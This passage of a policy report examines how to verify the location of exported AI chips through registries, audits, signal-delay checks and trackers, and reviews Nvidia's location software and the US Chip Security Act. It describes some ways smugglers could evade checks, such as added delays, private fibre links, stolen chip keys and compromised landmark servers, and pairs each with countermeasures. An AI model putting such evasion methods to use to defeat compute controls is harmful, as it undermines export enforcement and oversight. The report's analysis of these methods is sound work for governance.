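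BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to supervise the auditors. It would also have to deal with a conflict of interest, since an importer with something to hide would prefer a lenient auditor. The penalty for ignoring an approved plan wouldn't apply to an auditor that made every visit but didn't look carefully. BIS could repeat a random sample of the inspections itself and withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed obvious problems.

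### Foreign governments, secrecy and older chips

BIS can require reports as a condition of a licence, but it can't send inspectors into a foreign data centre if the owner or the local government refuses. Asking the owner to return chips avoids a visit, though BIS still needs a way to punish owners who ignore the request. It could refuse to let them buy more chips, but that won't deter a front company that already has all the chips it wants.

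When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stops requiring licences, it also loses a convenient way to require reports. In July 2026 it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates*. BIS could still make registration a condition of such an approval.

A registry would show which companies owned the most computing power and where they kept it, information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. Companies might also object to inspectors walking through their data centres. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site instead, after removing any storage that holds confidential data. Foreign governments might be less concerned about giving this information to an international registry than to the United States, but governments would first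 have to agree on who could see it.

Exempting small buyers would protect some privacy and reduce paperwork. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as these remain a small part of the market. A smuggler could still collect 10,000 chips through 1,250 such purchases, so sellers would need to watch for customers who split their orders.

Chips sold before the registry began would be the hardest to include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes finding them through owners' reports and physical inspections. Legitimate data centres could supply a list from their inventories, but a company that had bought smuggled H100s would have no reason to report them. Inspectors who chose chips at random from the registry would never select these unreported ones.

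## How signal delay can show where a chip is

Inspectors can visit only a few data centres, and a registry can't show whether an owner has moved a chip without reporting it. If a chip is online, a trusted computer can check its location much more often, without anyone entering the building or relying on the owner's word. The computer measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

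In April 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed using this method to enforce export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The technique is older. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already time signals to check that data stays in the required country. Brass and Aarne point out that researchers designed most of these schemes to catch cloud companies that move data abroad to save money, but a smuggler with a government's help would try much harder to evade the check.

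### The steps of a check

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, could check a chip as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number, as in any attestation, and starts a timer.
2. When the chip's signed reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the signature.
3. The server repeats the measurement and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network can only add delay.
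4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row. Several landmark servers can check the same chip to narrow down where it is.

Timing also exposes a dummy server that forwards the random number to the real chip in another country, because the detour takes extra time.

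This works only if the chip produces the signature during the timed exchange. Most AI chips can't communicate with a landmark server directly, so an ordinary processor in the same machine does it for them. The design note says this processor should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. If the processor could sign messages itself, the check would locate the processor, and the AI chip could be somewhere else.

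The owner has to cooperate too. Data centres' firewalls normally block unexpected signals from outside, so the owner has to let these ones through.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). This is roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let *T* be the round-trip time and *P* the shortest time in which the chip could process and sign the number, both in milliseconds. The signal then travels for at most *T* − *P* and covers at most 200 × (*T* − *P*) km. It has to cover the distance *D* between the server and the chip twice, so:

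2*D* ≤ 200 × (*T* − *P*)

*D* ≤ 100 × (*T* − *P*)

Each millisecond of round-trip travel time therefore allows at most 100 km of distance. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. The limit holds even if the signal takes different routes out and back, since both must be at least *D* long.

The server shouldn't subtract too much for processing. If it allows 1 ms for signing but the chip can sign in 0.2 ms, the calculated limit is 80 km too short. Subtracting nothing is always safe, although it makes the limit longer than necessary.

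### A chip declared in Johor

As an invented example, suppose a company declares that a chip is at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data centre is 40 km from a landmark server in Singapore. The shortest round trip takes 2.5 ms, and the chip needs at least 0.5 ms of that to sign the number. By the formula, the chip is at most 100 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 200 km from the server.

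The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would need at least 22 ms to get there and back. The Chinese island of Hainan is slightly closer, at about 2,000 km, which makes 20 ms a safer threshold. (This leaves aside the small islands and reefs that China holds in the South China Sea.)

| Shortest travel time, there and back | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
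|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia, but not China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Anywhere in a much larger area that includes southern Thailand, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Southern China, or Johor with a slow connection |

A short delay proves that the chip is near the server, but a long delay doesn't prove that it is far away, because commercial arrangements between networks can send internet traffic by indirect routes. Brass and Aarne report that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times further from Seoul. The check can therefore rule out China as a chip's location but can't confirm it.

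The Johor case is easy because China is far away. Brass and Aarne also consider a harder case, using real network data and a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach Osaka, so a chip there is at most 933 km from the server, and they conclude that it isn't in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away, and the delay can't show whether it is in China.

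The margin for the Tokyo chip is small. The closest corner of China, near the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km from Osaka. Another 0.5 ms on the round trip would have left that result inconclusive too. A landmark server in Tokyo would avoid the problem. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so even a local server there would have to receive a reply in under 2 ms to rule out China.

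The threshold is also based on signals travelling through fibre. Radio links and lasers between satellites can carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. For Johor, the threshold would fall from 20 ms to about 13 ms, and a chip that replied in 2 ms would still pass easily. In the Osaka example, the limit for the Tokyo chip would rise to 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai. Brass and Aarne applied the stricter rule to real delays and found that it would often fail to clear chips whose locations were declared truthfully, perhaps in more than half of cases.

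### Estimating a chip's position

Checking that a chip is not in China is enough to catch some smuggling, but a government might also want to confirm that the chip is at its declared site. For that, the landmark servers have to estimate how far away the chip probably is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two technical problems: converting each delay into a distance, and combining the distances into a position.

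One solution is for landmark servers to send signals to each other first. Because the distances between them are known, these signals show how long it usually takes to cover, say, 500 km in that region. The design note reports that researchers in Europe used 80 landmark servers to locate internet computers to within 100 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) achieved similar accuracy across much of the area it tested, mainly in the United States. This is often precise enough to identify the country, though not near a border.

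Those experiments located ordinary computers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a cloud server with an Nvidia B200. Measurements from 169 points on the internet placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. According to the abstract, they also ruled out all 11 false locations tested, although one result in the body of the paper is 9 out of 11. One of the 169 points had the wrong location on record, and the method discarded it because it contradicted the others.

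The B200 result is encouraging, but it comes from one server whose operator wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The researchers also timed replies from the cloud server as a whole and used a separate test to identify the chip, so a determined cheat might find a way to pass both tests with the server in one place and the chip in another.

Estimated positions are easier to manipulate than the strict limit. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can only slow signals down, which enlarges the possible area and looks suspicious. Brass and Aarne disagree, because a private fibre link avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. If a signal that would usually take 15 ms arrives in 8 ms over such a link, the chip will seem closer than it is.

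Whether a private link could defeat a location check depends on the method. A private link can't carry signals faster than light travels in fibre, so it wouldn't help a chip in China meet the 20 ms threshold in Singapore. But it could cause errors in a system that estimates distance from typical delays.

### The H100 prototype

Researchers have demonstrated a delay-based check on Nvidia's H100. They used the chip's built-in attestation to confirm its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a rented computing service. The demonstration showed that existing chips can take part in such a check and that the landmark servers don't need special hardware.

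The prototype is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" and don't say how precisely it located the chip, and neither do Transformer or Dorsey. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, also cites working H100 prototypes. Trade associations object that nobody has validated the method at global scale. Both claims can be true, since a prototype doesn't show how often the check would fail across thousands of data centres with different networks.

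### Nvidia's software

On 10 December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built its own location software, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. It had shown the feature privately but hadn't released it, and customers would be able to choose whether to install it. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia developed the software to let customers monitor their chips' performance. The location feature uses the chips' confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and can prove a chip's identity. It estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in communication between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs.

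Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, because they have stronger attestation than older ones. TechInformed reports that the company was also exploring options for earlier generations. Many of the chips already abroad are older H100s and A100s.

Nvidia's progress since then is unclear. Dorsey wrote in May 2026 that the company "offers" an opt-in location service, which suggests that it has released one. A few months later, Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development. None of these accounts includes the technology's accuracy or the number of customers using it.

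Even if the software works well, a company that plans to smuggle its chips won't install it. An honest data centre operator could use it to notice that a server had moved, or to reassure a supplier. BIS would learn nothing unless the customer or Nvidia passed on the results. By building the software, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has shown that it considers the method practical. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that Nvidia had acknowledged earlier that year that sending limited location data was technically feasible.

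### What a global system would cost

Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of running the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, IAPS reached the second figure by assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year.

Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper gives a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. They expected to need several dozen servers at most. They estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. At the higher figures, 36 servers would cost $108,000 to install and $234,000 a year to run, or about $810,000 over three years.

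The two estimates describe different systems. A few dozen servers might be enough to rule out China for most chips, while estimating positions accurately around the world would take several hundred. Neither estimate seems to include the staff needed to investigate suspicious results, who could easily cost more than the servers. But even $12.5 million a year, spread over 5 million chips, would be $2.50 per chip per year, a tiny fraction of what an AI chip costs.

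According to Transformer, one IAPS estimate is that the system could be ready in as little as six months.

### Satellite positioning and shipment trackers

A GPS receiver can use satellite signals to locate itself to within about 3 metres in good conditions, far more precisely than any delay-based method. But the signals often don't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite one attack that cost researchers about $200, and another in which a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

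Newer satellite signals are harder to forge. The design note suggests using authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, for data centres near a restricted country's border, where the owner would need to install an antenna. Brass and Aarne warn that someone might still record protected signals and replay them elsewhere. The antenna's position also doesn't show where the chip is unless something links the two, since an antenna on a roof in Johor could be connected to a chip in another country.

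Mobile phone networks can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 metres in a city, but this method has similar problems. It usually requires an antenna, and Brass and Aarne cite an attack on this kind of positioning that cost less than $120. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* recommends satellite positioning for phones and laptops and delay-based checks for AI chips. GeoComply has a commercial interest because it sells location checks, but the distinction is sensible.

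A tracker hidden in a crate can follow a shipment while the chips inside are switched off. Carriers' tracking records also show where they last scanned a package or container. But both methods track the box rather than its contents, so if somebody unpacks the servers and sends the empty crate on to its destination, the tracking data will still look normal. Trackers are therefore most useful before the chips reach the data centre, when a delay-based check can't locate them.

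### Chips that don't reply

A chip in a box or a warehouse can't respond to a landmark server. According to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips in transit, so the method usually can't detect a diversion as it happens. It can still reveal the diversion afterwards, because the missing chips never respond from the data centre that was supposed to receive them.

This requires a registry that sets a deadline for each chip's first reply and keeps up-to-date entries for resold and scrapped chips, so that officials can tell whether a chip's failure to reply is suspicious. If a chip stopped replying, BIS could then send an inspector or demand its return. Nobody has tested this combination. Like a registry alone, it would not cover chips already smuggled into China.

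### Manipulated networks

A chip's owner can deliberately delay its replies. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010), in which added delays shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The simplest remedy is to set a time limit and treat any chip that replies later as unverified. In the Johor example, delaying a reply beyond 20 ms would only attract attention.

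Chips that are where they were declared to be will sometimes respond slowly too. The design note recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging only a consistent pattern. Even then, if the system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of 5 million chips, officials would have 5,000 cases to investigate. The time limit is based on physics, but only a large trial could show how many correctly declared chips would miss it.

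Brass and Aarne suggest countering unusually fast private links by tracing the signal's route with help from internet providers, or by using the speed of light in a vacuum to calculate distance. They tried the second method only informally, with the high failure rate described above.

### Stolen keys and compromised servers

If somebody copied a chip's secret key, a cheap computer near the landmark server could reply in the chip's place. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says Nvidia stores the key inside the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but a government might have them.

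One proposed remedy is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a separate security processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. It estimates one to two years for development and another year for mass production and fitting to existing chips.

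Another remedy is to identify the chip by a fingerprint instead of the key. Tiny differences in manufacturing make each chip behave slightly differently, and software can measure these differences. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, correctly re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small-scale tests. Telling millions of chips apart is much harder, and the fingerprint would also have to stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

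Attackers could also take over the landmark servers. A single compromised server could clear a chip that was in China by reporting a falsely short delay, so the system should require several servers to agree. Brass and Aarne prefer to keep landmark servers out of countries that might tamper with them. They cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the servers shifted an estimated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* describes a method that tolerates some dishonest servers and reports tests of it on the internet, though not with AI chips.

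Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, a better combination of ratings than they give any other location check. But to prevent evasion, they recommend a registry and a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries, and neither exists yet. Without them, the method would probably catch careless smugglers but miss well-prepared ones. It also can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, because those chips are where they should be.

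### Why the method doesn't suit chips in consumer goods

The AI chips in a data centre have their own keys, run almost continuously and use fast, stable connections. Each one is also expensive enough to be worth checking. A washing machine's microcontroller usually has no secure key or internet connection, and nobody has a record of where that particular chip should be.

Some appliances connect to the internet, but a home network can add enough delay to make the distance limit useless. The household may also unplug the machine, sell it or move house without telling anyone. Phones are better candidates, but they already have satellite positioning, and locating them would raise much greater privacy concerns than locating a server.

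Adding a secure key and the software to use it could cost more than a simple chip is worth. It also wouldn't help much with the chips investigators find in Russian drones, because a part like a voltage converter can't communicate with a landmark server.

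## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory location checks

Nvidia's location software was optional at release, so a company planning to smuggle chips could leave it off. The Chip Security Act would order the US Commerce Department to require some form of check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor in the Senate.

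Supporters argue that China's AI companies depend on smuggled American chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill to a report by the House Select Committee on China, which concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

### The bill as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers the AI chips and computers that BIS classifies under 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" entries. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require "location verification" on each of these products before it is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

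The bill doesn't define location verification. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it is feasible when the bill becomes law. A delay-based check would probably qualify. But the product must be "outfitted with" the mechanism, which suggests that inspections alone would not be enough.

Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. They would not have to look for such information.

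The secretary would also have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how a smuggled chip works. Any mechanisms the secretary found appropriate would become mandatory within two years of the study. BIS would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like the registry that researchers have proposed.

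The location requirement applies only when somebody exports or transfers a chip. It would not cover a chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre until the owner sold it or sent it to another country.

### What changed in 2026

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares this version with the earlier one. Huizenga then drafted a third version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares all three, with the June text taken from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

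| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification, which the bill doesn't define | Several options, including audits and delay-based checks | Audits, attestations, delay-based checks or another method that gives "significant confidence" |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, if a company has credible information about diversion or tampering | Compulsory, if a check can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted | Optional for the secretary to require, if a check can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted |
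| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Further mechanisms the secretary finds appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them | Secretary may require them |

The most important change is to what counts as a check. The secretary could comply with either 2026 version by requiring audits, without any chip ever replying to a landmark server. (The "attestations" in the June text are statements by companies that their chips are accounted for, not the cryptographic kind.)

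Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal training, objects that its audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, so inspectors need to come at random or at very short notice. The secretary could require such inspections in the rules, since the quoted definition doesn't rule them out.

The March text could produce many more reports than the May 2025 text because it requires companies to report inconclusive checks as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. A check could be inconclusive because a chip is unplugged or has a slow connection. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

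The June text also narrows the bill. It exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards, and foundries that don't also design the chips. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

If this text became law on 31 December 2026, the secretary would have to give Congress a study of possible checks by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The first mandatory checks would begin by the end of December 2027, about six months later than under the original bill. Further mechanisms might not be mandatory until the end of 2030.

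### The defence bill

The full House has not voted on the Chip Security Act as a separate bill. Its supporters instead want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga had prepared a similar amendment to the previous year's defence bill, but the Chip Security Act did not become law then.

This attempt has got much further. In early December 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, with two other bills on chip exports. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed. Eastland's sources were people familiar with the private negotiations, who said the three bills had changed very little.

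The Chip Security Act had therefore survived the negotiations, but Congress still had to release the final text and vote on the package. Eastland describes the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept audits as an alternative to delay-based checks. Without the final text, it is unclear whether they also kept the optional reporting duty and the other limits from June.

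The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* reports that lawmakers and advocates thought a scandal at Nvidia made the chip bills more likely to pass, because it involved a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with the suspected agent, an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate with the American authorities.

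### Whether the checks would work at scale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The association's members would have to build the checks and could lose customers over them.

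Foster replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do it. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm his account. The account is believable because Nvidia had already built location software, but it doesn't answer the association's point that the method is untested.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether location checks are practical and worth the money. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says the report found that signal-based checks are the cheapest option under the bill. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, considers them the hardest to evade. If both are right, a version of the bill that lets companies choose audits could lead to more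 expensive and less reliable checks.

Nvidia has since taken steps that its critics can cite. Its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify to Congress behind closed doors, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery.

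This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it isn't evidence that tracking catches smugglers. Nvidia hasn't published the software's error rate. The software runs on the H100's generation of chips, but its cryptographic identity check works only on the two newer generations. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse.

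Nvidia also disputes the scale of chip smuggling. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Infobae, the company called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That could be true only if most of the alleged cases that Epoch AI added up were false.

### Security weaknesses and hidden controls

A flaw in location-check software could let hackers into a data centre, and if millions of chips ran that software, they would all have the flaw.

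David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made a broader version of this argument in an August 2025 blog post. He wrote that any backdoor (a hidden way to access or control a device) or kill switch (a way to disable it remotely) would be a gift to hackers, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will use it. He distinguished these from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

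A delay-based check doesn't need a backdoor or a kill switch, because the chip only has to prove its identity. But a check required by law isn't optional, so it falls between the two things Reber described. Under Nvidia's own policy, neoclouds abroad will also no longer be free to refuse its software.

Reber was responding to a dispute with China. On 31 July 2025, 11 weeks after Huizenga introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

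Chinese officials later reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the suspicion itself cost Nvidia. The dispute shows that a government can use an American tracking bill as a reason to distrust American chips before the bill has passed.

When Nvidia confirmed its location software that December, it repeated that there was no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025). The software that runs on customers' servers is open source, and according to TecnoAndroid, it only reads data and doesn't change how the server works. A suspicious government could check those claims by reading the code, but it couldn't rule out a function hidden in the chip itself.

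The bill's sponsors have tried to address the same concern in the text. The May 2025 version required the secretary to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, which could include disabling them. The June 2026 version drops that item and says nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). This is weaker than a ban, because the secretary may still be allowed to require either one.

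Foreign buyers may also consider Foster's next proposal. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip that failed this test presumably couldn't be used normally. The plan is separate from the Chip Security Act, but it makes it harder to assure other countries that location checks won't lead to remote control.

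### Sales and privacy

The Information Technology Industry Council, another association that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip bills could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export policy, according to The Straits Times. If tracking makes American chips more expensive or less trusted, some buyers might choose Huawei's. The Chip Security Act is also likely to create compliance costs for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

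Few of the sales at risk are in China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there and made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The bigger risk is to sales in countries where Nvidia can still sell its best chips, such as those in the Gulf and South-East Asia.

The sponsors argue that location checks could increase sales in such places. If the US government could verify where chips were, it might approve larger shipments or simplify licensing. Both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts require the secretary to recommend where controls could be relaxed, but neither guarantees that they will be. A buyer would have to accept the check before knowing whether licensing would become easier.

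The June text also lets the secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. The waiver would be hard to use, because the secretary would also have to find that the checks were inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers couldn't deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. The secretary would then have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

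Under the June text, an American cloud company could satisfy the requirement by periodically confirming that it still had all its chips, if it could show that it kept them under continuous, secure control. A Malaysian company could do so only if the secretary considered it reliable. Otherwise it would need audits, delay-based checks or another approved method. The bill could therefore give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

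Companies that sell location checks, such as GeoComply, could profit from the bill. FDD Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, both favour the bill but don't have that financial interest.

The privacy problem depends on what information leaves the data centre. A basic delay-based check reveals a chip's identity and approximate location. Fleet Intelligence sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and a supplier could learn much more about a customer's business from that data. The government's optional record of locations and users would be as sensitive as any other chip registry.

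The June text directs the secretary to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing further mechanisms, and to explain how the rules would work in countries that require certain data to stay within their borders. It doesn't limit how long BIS could keep the location record or which other agencies could see it, though Commerce could set those limits later in its rules.

### What a trial could settle

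A trial could measure how often a location check fails for chips that are where they should be. Fleet Intelligence's 100,000 chips could provide much of the data if Nvidia published the results.

The number of data centres in the trial matters as much as the number of chips. If the 100,000 chips were in 20 buildings, a faulty connection could make every chip in one building fail the location check, so the trial would reveal far less about different networks than one might expect from 100,000 chips. It would need to include many data centres, especially in countries with slow or indirect internet connections.

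The trial should also include people who try to cheat. They could move some chips without telling the operators of the landmark servers, forward signals from another building or interfere with the software. Outside security researchers could look for flaws at the same time. They might find serious weaknesses, but they couldn't prove that none remained. The operators could record how much staff time each false alarm took.

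Such a trial would largely settle whether the checks are feasible, which the Semiconductor Industry Association has questioned. It would show less about lost sales, because data centres that volunteer are probably more willing to accept tracking than those that don't. It also couldn't settle China's suspicion of the H20, since the regulator's complaint was partly about what the United States might do in future.

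Other disagreements are about policy. Congress has to decide whether catching more smugglers is worth some lost sales, whether American companies should face lighter checks than foreign ones, and whether BIS should keep a permanent record of chips in other countries. The question that worries foreign buyers most is whether the United States should be able to switch off a chip it finds in the wrong place, and even a perfectly accurate location check wouldn't settle that.

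## What control of AI compute needs to know about chips

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Johor, but it can't show who is using the chip or what for. How much this matters depends on the government's aim. The table compares three aims that recur in the debate on compute governance.

| | Enforcing export controls | Overseeing large training runs at home | Verifying an international agreement |
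|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Enough to classify the chip | Hardly any | Every plant that can make AI chips |
| Location | Country, or building if there are inspections | Building, for large data centres | Building, for nearly all AI chips |
| Owner | Company and its ultimate parent | Data-centre operator | Operator and responsible government |
| User | Large foreign customers of data centres | Anyone with enough computing power for a large run | Anyone using a monitored site |
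| Workload | Rarely | Total computing used for each large run | At least whether chips are training or running models |
| Share of chips | Controlled chips abroad | Those in the largest data centres | Nearly all, worldwide |

### Enforcing export controls

An exporter needs to know what a chip can do and whether American rules cover it, and can usually tell both from the model number. Avellar and Grunewald divide the remaining work into checking where the chip is, who gets it and what they use it for.

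What a chip is computing rarely affects whether its export is legal. One exception is that Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in certain countries under a US arms embargo. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking whether a customer's declared use fits its business. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, would prompt questions. They rate this check as low in effectiveness because a front company can choose a business that makes its computing look normal. They also warn that weapons work may not take an exceptional amount of computing power, so a determined group might get enough from domestic or smuggled chips.

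Export enforcement can be useful even if a few thousand chips still get through each year. If China's AI companies have to pay more and wait longer for smuggled chips, they can train fewer models.

### Overseeing training runs at home

Regulators usually decide which AI models to oversee by the number of calculations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶. A regulator therefore needs to know who is training a model and how much computing they have used, but doesn't need to know which foundry made the chips.

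An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second. If each chip averages 40% of that, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A regulator concerned only with training runs of that size could start with the largest data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that oversight could focus on 5 to 10 companies worldwide. It proposes that these companies notify the government before a large run, and that the biggest data centres later provide anonymised reports of how much their chips are used.

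Cloud companies already record much of this information, including chip-hours, power use and network traffic, for billing and maintenance. According to Ansari, software trained on such measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Ansari also points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

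### Verifying an international agreement

An agreement between rival governments is much more demanding, because a government that wants to cheat can spend billions of dollars and use its own intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for something else. Provenance matters here too, because inspectors would have to rule out secret chip factories, and a government could tamper with chips during production so that they later reported false information.

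The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

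Under these limits, somebody could use unmonitored chips for a run that needs approval. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would pass the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would take five years to reach the banned level. The 16-chip limit therefore makes it hard to cross the upper threshold at a single site, but compliance with the lower one depends largely on honesty.

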